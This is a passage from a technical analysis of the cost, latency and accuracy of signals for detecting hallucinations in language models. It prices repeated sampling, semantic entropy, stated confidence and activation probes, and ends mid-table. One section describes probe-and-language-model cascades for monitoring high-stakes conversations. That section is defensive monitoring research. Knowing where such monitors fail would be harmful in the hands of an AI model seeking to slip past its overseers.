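Comparing each answer with only one member of each existing group reduces the number of checks. If all ten answers agree, the program compares nine of them with the first in both directions, which takes 18 checks. Groups of 6, 3 and 1 take 24 checks if the largest group appears first and the smallest last, and 44 in the opposite order. The program needs all 90 checks only if all ten answers differ, so the questions the model handles worst take the most checks. Scoring a main answer against ten samples in both directions always takes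 20 checks.

The user, not the provider of the main model, runs these comparisons, so an API customer needs a machine to run the comparison model on or has to pay for access to one. Kuhn and colleagues used a version of DeBERTa with 1.5 billion parameters. One comparison took less time than generating a single token with their main model, so they found the added computation small next to that of generating the answers. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 because its judgments agreed well with those of human raters. Kossen and colleagues used DeBERTa for short answers and GPT-3.5 for sentences. If each comparison took 120 input tokens, 90 comparisons would take 10,800, plus a one-word reply to each. A comparison model that reasons before replying would do so 90 times, so a model that answers directly is a better choice.

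Comparisons also add latency, because they can't start until the samples exist. Bouchard and Chauhan advise against entailment scorers in applications that need fast replies. Grouping answers one at a time makes some checks wait for others. Sending all 90 checks at once takes roughly as long as one check, but up to 72 of them are unnecessary.

If the user requests the samples together with the main answer, the wait for text depends on the slowest of the eleven replies.

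### Why reasoning raises the bill

With a 1,000-token prompt, a 40-token answer and 1,000 reasoning tokens, most of the output is reasoning that the user never sees.

| Request | Input tokens | Output tokens without reasoning | Output tokens with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main answer | 1,000 | 40 | 1,040 |
| Confidence stated in the same reply | 30 extra | 8 extra | 8 extra |
| Ten more samples | 10,000 extra | 400 extra | 10,400 extra |

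Sampling multiplies the output by 11 in both cases, but reasoning raises the number of extra output tokens from 400 to 10,400. Prompt caching lowers the price of the 10,000 repeated input tokens but not of the output. It matters more for a question about a 50,000-token document with a short answer and little reasoning, where the prompt makes up most of the tokens. Requests sent at the same time may miss the discount if they reach the server before it has stored the prompt.

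Each sample has to include its own reasoning. The user can't save money by generating the reasoning once and sampling only the visible answer, because those samples, like logprobs for the visible answer, would reflect only one run of reasoning.

Reasoning also makes the wait less predictable. A run with 3,000 reasoning tokens takes about 61 seconds, and one with 1,000 takes about 21. If the main answer takes 21 seconds and one of ten samples takes 61, the check delays the answer by 40 seconds. Lowering the reasoning effort for the samples would shorten them, but they would then show how consistent the model is at low effort, and some of the disagreement with the main answer would come from the change of setting.

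### When the API refuses a temperature

Developers cannot set the temperature for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Argon. Responses still vary across repeated calls at the provider's default, so exact matching, SelfCheckGPT and discrete semantic entropy remain possible.

A user who can't change the default temperature can't generate a low-temperature main answer. Manakul and colleagues generated theirs at temperature 0, and Farquhar and colleagues at 0.1. At the default, the main answer is just another random sample. If the model's answers split 60%, 30% and 10%, the served answer will differ from the most common one 40% of the time. The user can fix this by serving the most common answer among the samples. This uses no extra tokens, but nobody can see an answer until enough samples have arrived, so the reply can't be streamed as the model writes it. An operator who serves the first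 reply instead should score it by its own agreement with the others, because semantic entropy doesn't show whether that reply came from the 10%.

Users also lose control over how much the samples vary. Raising the temperature makes answers more diverse and less accurate, and Kuhn and colleagues got the best AUROC for semantic entropy at an intermediate temperature of 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 and did not find the method particularly sensitive to the sampling scheme. The first study used models without instruction training and the second used chat models, which may explain the difference. Neither study tested models that reason at length.

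Temperature changes the scale of the signal, even if it doesn't change the ranking. If each possible answer is a single token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 turns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and the semantic entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.59. A provider that changes a hidden default temperature could therefore move answers across a customer's threshold without changing the model.

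A fixed default temperature could also be too low for some models. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) cautions that instruction-tuned models may produce nearly identical answers even when they are uncertain, which leaves the entropy close to zero. Users can try a higher temperature if the API allows it. The strongest closed models don't, so their customers can only grade some answers and check whether the wrong ones vary more than the right ones.

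### Rephrasing the question

A user who cannot set the temperature can still vary the prompt. In *Just rephrase it!*, Yang and Chen (2024) asked closed models several rewordings of one question and used the similarity of the answers as the measure of confidence. They give rewording rules simple enough to memorize and report significantly better calibration than their baseline.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that rewording can replace temperature control on current models. The work predates reasoning models with fixed sampling settings, and better calibration doesn't imply better ranking of right and wrong answers. More recently, *BEACON* (2026) feeds 31 features to one detector, including how stable the answers are under paraphrase. It reports an AUROC of 0.825 in its best run, compared with 0.595 for semantic entropy alone on the same benchmark, but doesn't isolate how much of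 the gain comes from paraphrasing.

Rewording may catch some errors that plain resampling misses, if a model repeats a wrong answer under one wording but not under another. It can also raise false alarms, because a careless rewording changes the question. "When was she born?" asks for a full date and "What year was she born?" doesn't, so a program that requires entailment both ways would count the two right answers as disagreement. If the question comes after a long document, the server can reuse the computation for the document, but if it comes first, each new wording breaks the match with the cached prompt and the server has to process the document again.

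### Getting by with fewer samples

The easiest way to reduce computation is to take fewer samples and accept slightly worse performance. With a language model as the checker, Manakul and colleagues cut SelfCheckGPT from 20 samples to 4, which removed 80% of the samples and comparisons. The correlation with human ratings fell only from 0.783 to 0.765. The word-counting version needed the most samples before its performance leveled off. Bouchard and Chauhan used 15 samples to make their comparison of methods robust and say that fewer are enough in practice.

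*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) changes the estimator instead. With two samples, discrete semantic entropy can take only two values, 0 if the answers agree in meaning and 0.69 if they don't. Two matching answers are weak evidence that the model is certain, so a score of 0 overstates its certainty. The paper's Bayesian estimator starts with a prior over the probability of each meaning, updates it with the samples, and returns the average entropy under the posterior.

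Suppose there are K possible meanings, c_j of the N samples have meaning j, and α is a constant that sets the strength of the starting belief (a Dirichlet distribution). Using only the counts, the estimate is

E[SE] = ψ(1 + Kα + N) − Σ [(α + c_j) / (Kα + N)] ψ(α + c_j + 1),

where ψ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm. With three meanings and α = 1, the estimate is 0.83 before any samples. Two matching samples lower it to 0.78, and two different ones raise it to 0.88. So a pair of samples moves the estimate only slightly.

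The sequence probabilities narrow the estimate much more. If the model produced an answer with probability 0.95, the meaning of that answer must have a probability of at least 0.95, because other wordings can only add to it. With three possible meanings, this one sample is enough to show that the entropy is no higher than 0.23. The estimator discards every distribution over meanings that violates such limits. The true number of meanings is unknown in advance, so the estimator averages over the numbers found in a set of training prompts.

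After each sample, the method computes the variance of its probability distribution over the entropy and stops sampling once that variance is small enough, so it draws more samples for hard questions than for easy ones.

Ciosek and colleagues tested this on three open models and four question sets, with 800 test questions for each combination. On average, their estimator needed 41% fewer samples than the estimators of Farquhar and colleagues to reach the same AUROC, or about six samples instead of ten. The table shows the AUROC on trivia questions when every question gets the same number of samples.

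| Model | Counts only, 2 samples | Bayesian, 2 samples | Counts only, 5 samples | Bayesian, 5 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.670 | 0.737 | 0.734 | 0.763 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.699 | 0.768 | 0.775 | 0.792 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.638 | 0.682 | 0.688 | 0.691 |

The advantage is largest with two samples and nearly disappears at five for Mistral, the largest of the three models. With Mistral, the estimator also needed at least three samples per question on average to beat methods that don't use semantic entropy, such as the probability of a single low-temperature answer. A user who can draw only two samples per question from such a model may do better with logprobs alone.

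The main obstacle is that the estimator needs sequence probabilities. Ciosek and colleagues call this information key to their results, so customers who get no logprobs can't achieve the 41% saving. They could use the version based on counts, but the published saving doesn't apply to it. Training also takes computation. The researchers used 200 prompts for each combination of model and question set, from data with 100 sampled answers per prompt. The prompts need no correctness labels, but they have 20,000 answers in total. If the estimator needs all of them, saving four samples per question makes up for this after about 5,000 questions.

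A user who can see only the model's text can still stop sampling early without any statistical model. Suppose an answer passes if at least seven of ten samples match it. Once seven samples have matched, or four have not, the remaining samples cannot change the decision.

| Chance that a sample matches the main answer | Average samples until the decision is settled |
|---|---|
| 95% | 7.4 |
| 60% | 8.1 |
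| 20% | 5.0 |

The saving is 19% to 50% in these cases, but it requires waiting for some samples before requesting others. Run one at a time, seven samples at 21 seconds each take about two and a half minutes. Requesting four in parallel, then three more, then the last three only if the decision is still open keeps most of the saving with two or three waits. Overnight checks can run fully in sequence, while a live chat service may have to request all ten samples at once.

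## One workload priced and timed under each signal

The example workload is a support question with a 2,000-token prompt, mostly instructions and retrieved documents. Claude Fable 5.2 reasons for 1,500 tokens and then writes a 300-token answer. In late November 2026, the price table in Anthropic's *Prompt caching* listed this model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The prompt costs $0.016, the reasoning $0.060 and the visible answer $0.012, or $0.088 in total. Reasoning accounts for about two-thirds of that, so the cost of a check depends mainly on whether the model has to reason again.

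### What each check adds to the bill

The table lists prices for the checks that a Fable 5.2 customer can buy. The follow-up call resends the prompt and the answer with a 30-token request for a confidence score. Its output is set at 432 tokens, GPT-4o's average when Gros and Devanbu let it reason before rating each line of a program.

| Check | Extra input tokens | Extra output tokens | Extra cost | Total bill, relative to the answer alone |
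|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the same reply | 30 | 15 | $0.0008 | 1.01 times |
| Confidence in a follow-up call | 2,330 | 432 | $0.036 | 1.4 times |
| Ten more samples | 20,000 | 18,000 | $0.880 | 11 times |
| Ten more samples, with prompt caching | 20,000 | 18,000 | $0.728 | 9.3 times |

A company with 100,000 such questions a month pays $8,800 for the answers. Stated confidence adds $84 if the model gives it in the same reply and about $3,600 if it takes a second call. Ten samples add at least $72,800.

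The cost of the follow-up call drops to about $0.019, nearly all of it for input, if the model skips its reasoning. The company could also send back the original reasoning for the model to consult when judging the answer, which adds $0.012 because Anthropic counts it as input. A lower effort setting saves output tokens, but Anthropic warns that changing the effort can invalidate the cached messages, so the prompt may go back to full price.

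Caching saves little on the samples because the prompt accounts for only 18% of their cost. Anthropic charges $10 per million tokens to store a prompt for five minutes and $0.20 per million to read it back. The first request costs $0.092, slightly more than without caching, and each later one costs $0.0724. A stored prompt becomes available only when the first response starts, so if the company sends all eleven requests at once, it will probably pay the storage price for each. The total would then be $1.01, compared with $0.97 without caching. The company can avoid this by sending one request first and the other ten when the first response begins.

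Short prompts may not qualify. The minimum is 512 tokens for Fable 5.2 but 2,048 for the older Claude Opus 4.7, so this prompt would be 48 tokens too short for Opus 4.7. The API returns no error, so the customer can tell only from the usage figures in the response.

The company must also pay to compare the samples. A 300-token answer has about 13 sentences, and SelfCheckGPT checks each one against each of ten samples. That takes 130 requests of roughly 400 tokens, or 52,000 input tokens. With Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest model, this costs about half a cent if each reply is one word. With Fable 5.2, the input alone would cost $0.42.

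### Cheaper models and batch discounts

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The next table uses the same token counts for four models.

| Model | One answer | Eleven answers | Eleven answers, with prompt caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $0.110 | $1.21 | $1.04 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.088 | $0.97 | $0.82 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.044 | $0.48 | $0.41 |
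| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.0011 | $0.012 | $0.010 |

Output costs five times as much as input on all four models, so the multiples barely change from model to model, but the dollar amounts vary widely. Eleven answers from Haiku 5.5 cost about a seventh as much as one answer from Fable 5.2, so a company that finds Haiku good enough can afford repeated sampling on every question. However, Haiku's samples show how uncertain Haiku is and are weak evidence of whether Fable would get the question right.

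Real token counts also differ between models. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 reasons at high effort by default and Opus 5.5 at medium. The same prompt may therefore use fewer reasoning tokens on Opus, which would make the price gap wider than the table shows.

Companies that can wait for results can get a discount. Anthropic's *Pricing*, which predates Fable 5.2, lists a 50% discount on input and output for requests sent through its Batch API, and OpenAI offers the same discount on GPT-6 Astra. If Anthropic's discount also applies to Fable 5.2, an operator could answer the customer live at full price and run the ten samples as a batch, for a total of $0.53, or six times the base cost. The warning would arrive too late to stop a wrong answer, but the operator could still use it to decide which answers to correct. An auditor with no customer waiting could run everything at half price.

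### A probe on rented hardware

A probe can't be run on Fable 5.2 through this API at any price, so the nearest alternative is an open model on rented hardware. Suppose a company rents a server with eight GPUs for $20 an hour, and the server generates 2,000 tokens a second across all concurrent requests. These are round figures for illustration, and real throughput varies with the model and the software. An answer with 1,800 output tokens takes 0.9 seconds of server time, which costs half a cent. The probe adds too little computation to the forward pass to change this figure.

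The cost of half a cent per answer applies only when the server is busy, because the rent is about $14,600 a month however many questions it answers. At 100,000 questions a month, each answer costs 14.6 cents, which is more than Fable 5.2 costs. The server becomes cheaper than the API at about 166,000 questions a month, provided the open model is good enough for the job.

Labels add a fixed cost. If grading a 300-token answer takes three minutes at $30 an hour, 3,000 labeled answers cost $4,500. Gros and Devanbu note that probes need the most labels of the methods they compared, because a probe fits weights for a long vector, while rescaling a stated confidence or a sampling score requires fitting only two numbers.

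Whether the probe is worth that money depends on how busy the server is. At 100,000 questions a month, the server is idle about 97% of the time. Ten more samples per question would raise its load to 38% and leave the rent unchanged, so the company could sample every answer and skip most of the labeling. At full load, about 2.9 million answers a month, ten samples per answer would require ten more servers and another $146,000 a month. The probe would run on the existing server for a one-time cost of $4,500, plus the cost of new labels whenever the model changes.

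A customer who stays with Fable 5.2 can run a reader model instead. One GPU at $2 an hour costs about $1,460 a month, or 1.5 cents per answer at 100,000 answers a month. That is 17% of the price of the answer and much less than sampling costs.

### Waiting for the warning

Suppose again that the first token takes half a second and each later one takes 20 milliseconds. The 1,500 reasoning tokens take 30 seconds, so the first visible word appears after 30.5 seconds and the answer ends after 36.5 seconds. For simplicity, the table uses the same speeds for the open model.

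| Signal | Warning arrives after | Relative to the visible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last prompt token | 0.5 seconds | 30 seconds before it |
| Probe on each answer token | 30.5 seconds onward | During it |
| Reader model on the finished answer | 36.7 seconds | After it |
| Confidence in the same reply | 36.8 seconds | After it |
| Ten parallel samples, with comparisons | About 38 seconds, if none runs long | After it |
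| Confidence in a follow-up call | 45.6 seconds | After it |
| Ten samples one at a time | Over 6 minutes | After it |

Ten samples cost about twenty times as much as a follow-up call but can finish sooner. Gros and Devanbu note that an operator with enough capacity can run the samples in parallel, whereas a follow-up call must wait for the answer. For interactive use, they suggest showing the output first and the confidence slightly later.

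That suggestion suits human readers. By Anthropic's rule of thumb, 300 tokens are about 225 words, which take nearly a minute to read, so a warning that arrives nine seconds after the answer ends still reaches most readers before they finish. It comes too late for a software agent that acts on the answer at once, so the operator should hold the agent's action until the check is done.

A customer may not have enough capacity to run the samples in parallel. OpenAI's lowest listed usage tier for GPT-6 Astra allows a million tokens a minute. If input and output both count toward the limit, that is enough for 263 of these answers a minute without checks, but only 23 with ten extra samples each. The customer would reach the token limit long before the separate limit of 5,000 requests.

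Running ten samples also delays the warning until the slowest one finishes. If one run in ten takes longer than a minute, the chance that at least one of ten samples does is 65%. Using only the first eight to finish cuts the chance of waiting over a minute to 7%. But the slow runs may be the ones where the model had trouble with the question, so leaving them out could make the answer look more reliable than it is. An operator should compare the discarded runs with the others on graded questions before relying on this shortcut.

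Customers can also run the samples in fast mode, which for Fable 5.2 is up to 2.5 times as fast at double the price, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Ten samples would then cost $1.76 and take about 15 seconds at the top speed, so even a sample with twice as much reasoning as the main answer would finish first. The samples couldn't reuse the main answer's cached prompt, because changing the speed setting invalidates the cache.

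### Warnings before the answer and during it

A warning is most useful before the answer, because the operator can still choose not to generate the answer. A probe on the last prompt token can give such a warning. Repeated sampling can too, if the operator withholds the main answer until the samples are finished, but by then the operator has paid for all of them. Asking the model to state its confidence before it solves the problem costs little but may be useless, as it was for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics in *Beyond Calibration*.

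A warning during the answer needs a signal that works on individual tokens. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built one that detects invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, rather than false claims in general. An entity occupies a definite run of tokens, so each token can be labeled, whereas a claim may not be complete until the end of the sentence. The researchers used web searches to check the entities in long answers and marked the tokens of the invented ones. They then trained linear probes and other small classifiers to score each token as the model writes it.

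On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, their detector had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, which also requires generating extra answers. The labeling was expensive, but labeled answers from one model could also be used to train good detectors for others. The detectors also identified wrong answers to mathematics problems, although they were trained only on entities. They still can't be expected to catch every kind of error. For example, an answer that omits an essential warning may contain no invented entity.

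In the example workload, an invented name at the hundredth answer token appears after 32.5 seconds, four seconds before the answer ends. If the application holds back the latest ten tokens, it can mark or replace a short name before the user sees it, and the text arrives 0.2 seconds late. Stopping the answer at the name saves less than a cent at Fable 5.2's prices, because only 200 tokens remain and the customer has already paid for the reasoning.

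Checking every entity also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of genuine entities, a fully correct answer containing 15 of them has a 26% chance of getting at least one flag. That may be acceptable if the flag only underlines a name, but it would be a poor rule for blocking whole answers.

Users without access to the model's activations can get a rough version of this by telling the model to state its confidence after each claim as it writes. At 15 tokens per confidence statement, ten claims add 150 output tokens, which cost $0.006 and take three seconds.

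### Cascades

What a cascade costs depends mostly on how many answers go on to the second, costlier check. If c₀ is the cost of the answer, c₁ the cost of the cheap signal, c₂ the cost of the second check and d the share of answers that go on to it, then

average cost per answer = c₀ + c₁ + d × c₂.

With Fable 5.2, the answer costs $0.088 and stated confidence adds $0.0008. Ten samples requested afterwards cost $0.74 if the first sample request caches the prompt.

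| Share of answers sampled | Average cost per answer | Relative to the answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.126 | 1.4 times |
| 20% | $0.238 | 2.7 times |
| 50% | $0.461 | 5.2 times |
| 100% | $0.832 | 9.5 times |

The operator can't always choose d freely. In Dai and Wang's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 68% of its answers a confidence of 100, so an operator relying on that score could send up to 32% of answers to the second check, or all of them, but no share in between.

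The formula leaves out the errors that the cheap signal misses, which never reach the second check. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the cheap signal sends 200 answers to sampling, including 60 of the wrong ones, and sampling detects 80% of the wrong answers it examines. The cascade catches 48 errors. Sampling all 1,000 answers would catch 80 but cost about $594 more, or $18.60 for each additional error caught. If a wrong answer costs the company $20, the extra sampling saves only slightly more than it costs, before counting the work of handling false alarms.

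A cascade also makes some customers wait longer, because the cheap signal has to finish before the samples start. A customer whose answer goes on to the second check waits about 75 seconds instead of 37. With d at 20%, this affects one customer in five and adds only about eight seconds to the average wait.

An early signal shortens this wait. Suppose a company runs the open model on a busy server at half a cent per answer and sends the doubtful 30% of questions to Fable 5.2. If it chooses them with a probe on the last prompt token, the open model doesn't write those answers, the average cost is about $0.030, and a customer whose question goes to Fable waits about 37 seconds. If the company decides after the open model has finished, the average cost rises only to $0.031, but the same customer waits 73 seconds. However, a probe on the prompt may be slightly less accurate than one on the finished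 answer.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested a cascade that starts with a probe. The task was to spot conversations in which a model's output could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice, whether or not the output was correct. They trained the probe on activations from Llama 3.3 70B, using conversations that GPT-4o had written and labeled, and tested it on six other datasets of medical notes, requests to use software tools, and other conversations. The probe's average AUROC was above 0.91, about the same as for language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters that read the conversation as text. The probe needed about a millionth of their compute, because Llama had already computed the activations.

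With the threshold set for false alarms on 1% of low-stakes conversations, the probe alone caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, while the best language model caught 55%. The researchers therefore used the probe to decide which conversations a language model should read. They ranked all conversations by probe score, sent the k% closest to the middle of the ranking to the language model, and averaged the two scores for those. With k at 40, the language model read the conversations between the 30th and 70th percentiles.

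A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B that read only that 40% did as well as the same model reading everything. In the formula, d falls from 1 to 0.4 and the cost of monitoring falls by a factor of 2.5. McKenzie and colleagues report savings of two to three times for equal performance. Adding a language model to the probe improved the results even when that model did worse than the probe by itself, which suggests that the two made different mistakes. The cascade came close to matching the strongest language model reading everything, with much less compute. Google's team also tested a cascade with its misuse probes, and that cascade deferred only about 8% of cases to a language model.

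An operator looking for errors should be careful about copying the method, because McKenzie and colleagues balanced their test sets so that half the conversations were high-stakes. That balance makes the middle of the ranking a sensible place to look for doubtful cases. If only 10% of answers are wrong, the doubtful cases lie nearer the 90th percentile of risk, and sending the middle 40% to a second check would spend most of the money on answers that are probably right. They also dropped conversations that GPT-4o rated ambiguous, which would have been the hardest for the probe. The probe also reacted to telltale words, which wrong answers usually lack. For example, it flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery because the question contained the word "emergency".

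The company could still combine the two kinds of detector. The threshold for checking an answer depends on the cost of an error, and a stakes probe could raise the estimate of that cost for a question about drug doses and lower it for one about film titles. The company would then use its ten samples on the questions where a mistake would do the most harm.

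## What accuracy the extra access or compute buys

Results from separate papers can't show whether signals that need more access or compute catch more errors, because each paper uses its own models, questions and grading. *OpenHalDet*, the benchmark from June 2026, compares 16 detection methods on the same answers. Its researchers had four open models answer questions from 17 datasets, which include trivia, school mathematics, summaries, code and calls to software tools. Methods that compare samples used the same five extra answers per question, sampled at temperature 1. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers against references, and the researchers dropped replies in which the model declined to answer. They trained the methods that need it on 60% of each dataset.

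The table gives the average AUROC of each family of methods, multiplied by 100, so 50 is guessing.

| Access | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 66.07 | 67.64 | 60.56 | 61.79 |
| Gray-box | 66.47 | 67.76 | 64.61 | 65.16 |
| White-box | 65.91 | 69.05 | 64.97 | 65.75 |

Gray-box methods lead on Llama 3.2 3B, but all three families are within 0.6 points of each other. White-box methods lead on the other three models, by only 0.4 to 1.3 points over gray-box methods. The ranking also changes with the task. On Llama 3.2 3B, white-box methods did best on science questions (66.57, against 57.95 for gray-box), gray-box methods on multilingual reading (73.36), and black-box methods on summaries (60.76).

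Access to activations adds almost nothing in these averages, but an operator uses a single method, and the eight white-box methods score from 56.67 to 75.45 on Llama 3.2 3B. The next table compares individual signals.

| Signal | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 57.99 | 63.78 | 59.52 | 61.83 |
| Best text comparison of five samples | 69.25 | 71.93 | 62.48 | 62.72 |
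| Average logprob of one answer | 66.35 | 73.19 | 64.84 | 68.55 |
| P(True) | 67.19 | 69.72 | 71.77 | 70.59 |
| Average log-likelihood of five samples | 68.41 | 68.04 | 64.80 | 64.71 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's probe | 74.53 | 78.42 | 75.68 | 73.29 |

The probe beats the best black-box or gray-box method on all four models, by 2.7 to 5.3 points. This is a fair test of the probe because every column uses the same probe method, while the second row shows whichever text comparison did best on each model.

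### Access without labels

The probe's lead comes from labels as well as access. It was trained on graded answers to the same kinds of question, whereas the black-box and gray-box methods had no training. Two white-box methods used no labels, or used them only to decide which end of the scale meant "wrong". One finds a direction in the activations that classifies a statement and its opposite consistently, and the other measures how widely the activations of the five samples spread. Both did worse than P(True) on every model, so an engineer who has the weights but no graded answers is probably better off starting with P(True) or the average logprob.

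Training on labels doesn't guarantee a good probe either. One method trained on labels, with features built from attention and from changes between layers, never scored above 61.09. The benchmark also includes a "semantic entropy probe", but its researchers trained it on correctness labels, so its scores can't be used to test Kossen and colleagues' finding that a probe trained on entropy transfers better to new topics.

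For a user with logprobs, the extra samples mostly did not improve detection accuracy. The average log-likelihood of five samples beat both single-answer signals by about a point on Llama 3.2 3B, but did worse than at least one of them on the other three models. Gabriel and Wang's comparison on short factual questions gave a similar result.

Semantic entropy did worse than this, with overall scores of 58 to 62. On Llama 3.2 3B it scored 79.14 on trivia but 50.33 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The GSM8K score is probably low because the answers include their working, and two correct solutions rarely entail each other.

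A user with only text access gains more from samples, but the size of the gain depends on the model. The best sample comparison beat verbalized confidence by 8 to 11 points on the Llama models and by 1 to 3 points on the Qwen models.

The researchers also timed the methods on Llama 3.2 3B, including the time to generate the samples as well as score them. Methods that generate repeatedly were consistently slower than those that reuse a single answer's logprobs or activations. The extra time improved accuracy little on question answering and somewhat more on reasoning and code.

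No score in the benchmark's published tables is below 50, although several methods come close to it on many datasets. A method that only guesses should score below 50 about half the time, so the researchers may have reversed signals that scored below 50. That would raise the weak methods' scores and the family averages but barely change the strong probes' scores.

### What a few points of AUROC are worth

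The table estimates how many errors each signal would catch in the support workload, where 100 of every 1,000 answers are wrong. It assumes that the Llama 3.1 8B scores hold for this workload and that the operator accepts false alarms on 20% of right answers. It also assumes that each signal's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong ones.

| Signal | AUROC | Errors caught out of 100 |
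|---|---|---|
| Flagging 20% of answers at random | 50.0 | 20 |
| Verbalized confidence | 63.8 | 37 |
| Text comparison of five samples | 71.9 | 49 |
| Average logprob | 73.2 | 51 |
| Probe | 78.4 | 61 |

Sampling catches 12 more errors per 1,000 answers than verbalized confidence. If a wrong answer costs $20 and a human check costs $2, each extra error caught saves $18, so the 12 save $216, or about 22 cents per answer. Five extra samples from Claude Fable 5.2 cost 44 cents without caching, so sampling every answer saves money only if a wrong answer costs more than about $38. Five samples from Claude Haiku 5.5 cost about half a cent, well below the 22 cents saved.

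The probe catches 24 more errors than verbalized confidence, which saves about 43 cents per answer. At that rate, $4,500 of labeling would pay for itself after roughly 10,400 answers. The AUROCs come from a model with 8 billion parameters, so the dollar amounts are only illustrative for Fable 5.2. A stronger model probably makes fewer errors, which would lower the savings from every signal in the table.

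### A model's chance of success on a question

AUROC measures ranking only. The Brier score, where lower is better, also reflects calibration:

B = (1/N) Σ (sᵢ − cᵢ)²,

where sᵢ is the confidence in answer i and cᵢ is its outcome, 1 for right or 0 for wrong. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, replaced cᵢ with μᵢ, the model's chance of success on question i. They estimated it by sampling 100 answers to each question and counting how many were right.

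The two targets can give very different scores. Suppose a model gets a question right 70 times out of 100 and a method reports a confidence of 0.70. The method's score against the chance of success is 0, which is perfect. Its expected score against single answers is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, because each answer is either right or wrong. Yang and colleagues prove that the gap between the two scores always equals the variance of correctness from one sample to the next, averaged over the questions.

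An operator deciding whether to show an existing answer needs to know how likely that answer is to be right. The model's chance of success on the question matters earlier, when the operator is choosing which model to use or how many attempts to make. If that chance is p, a second attempt adds p(1 − p) to the chance of getting at least one right answer. The gain is 0.09 for a question with p = 0.9 and 0.24 for one with p = 0.4, so extra attempts should go to the harder question first. They help only if there is a way to recognize the right answer among the attempts, such as software tests for code.

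Yang and colleagues tested three open models: Olmo 3 7B, Qwen3-8B with reasoning off, and gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Every method except repeated sampling estimated the chance of success from the question alone. For verbalized confidence, they gave the model a scale from "almost no chance" to "almost certain" and prompted it to reason before choosing a probability. The probe was a linear classifier on the activation at the question's last token, averaged over all layers.

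They then plotted each method's compute, measured in generated tokens, against its Brier score. The probe took less compute than generating one token. Verbalized confidence took about as much as generating an answer, because the model reasoned first, and ten samples took as much as ten answers. In all 21 combinations of model and dataset, the probe beat a baseline that picked a confidence at random between 0 and 1.

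The table gives Brier scores on trivia (TriviaQA), harder factual questions (SimpleQA), competition mathematics (AIME) and graduate-level science (GPQA). "Corrected" means recalibrated on labeled questions.

| Model and dataset | Random | Verbalized | Verbalized, corrected | Ten samples | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.287 | 0.246 | 0.166 | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Qwen3-8B, SimpleQA | 0.311 | 0.467 | 0.027 | 0.166 | 0.031 |
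| Qwen3-8B, AIME | 0.280 | 0.409 | 0.133 | 0.128 | 0.058 |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 0.211 | 0.272 | 0.135 | 0.166 | 0.157 |
| gpt-oss-20b, TriviaQA | 0.264 | 0.120 | 0.081 | 0.138 | 0.103 |
| gpt-oss-20b, SimpleQA | 0.301 | 0.189 | 0.022 | 0.062 | 0.026 |
| gpt-oss-20b, AIME | 0.237 | 0.058 | 0.055 | 0.039 | 0.097 |
| gpt-oss-20b, GPQA | 0.239 | 0.107 | 0.090 | 0.107 | 0.146 |

Qwen3-8B's verbalized confidence was worse than random on three of the seven datasets, all hard. gpt-oss-20b's was good without any correction, and after correction it matched or beat the probe on all seven. The probe still did better on all seven with Olmo and on five with Qwen3-8B. One possible explanation, which the experiment doesn't test, is that gpt-oss-20b works out part of the answer while it reasons about its chances, and the other two models had less opportunity to do so.

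Beating a random confidence is easy, since answering "50%" every time does so by 1/12, or 0.083, on average. Qwen3-8B got only 3.1% of the SimpleQA questions right, and a constant confidence of 3.1% would have scored at most 0.030, slightly better than the probe's 0.031. The probe's ranking of the questions had a correlation of only 0.03 with the actual chances of success on SimpleQA and −0.01 on GPQA. On both datasets, the probe had learned roughly how hard the questions were overall but little about which ones were harder. Its correlations were much higher on trivia (0.64) and on MATH, a set of mathematics problems (0.71).

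The probe also failed when the test subject differed from the training subject. After training on school mathematics, it scored 0.518 on SimpleQA with Qwen3-8B and 0.863 with gpt-oss-20b, both far worse than random. After training on TriviaQA, which has factual questions like SimpleQA's, it scored 0.059 and 0.089. The training labels need many sampled answers per question, but the probe did about as well with ten as with 100 on the two datasets where the researchers tried the smaller number.

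More samples didn't always help. Going from 5 to 20 samples improved the score for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA from 0.143 to 0.124 but worsened it for gpt-oss-20b from 0.127 to 0.141. If a model's most common answer is wrong, extra samples only raise the confidence the method assigns to it.

### Test sets that give away the answer

Some of the high scores reported for probes come from how researchers built the tests. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined six common test corpora and found that four put both the correct answer and a hallucinated one in the prompt. The model reads the answers instead of writing its own, so a probe on its activations can pick up differences in wording unrelated to whether the model would have made a mistake.

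To measure this, they built a baseline with no access to any model. It compares the hallucinated and reference answers by the words they share, giving rare words more weight. The table gives its AUROC.

| Test corpus | Are the answers in the prompt? | AUROC of the text baseline |
|---|---|---|
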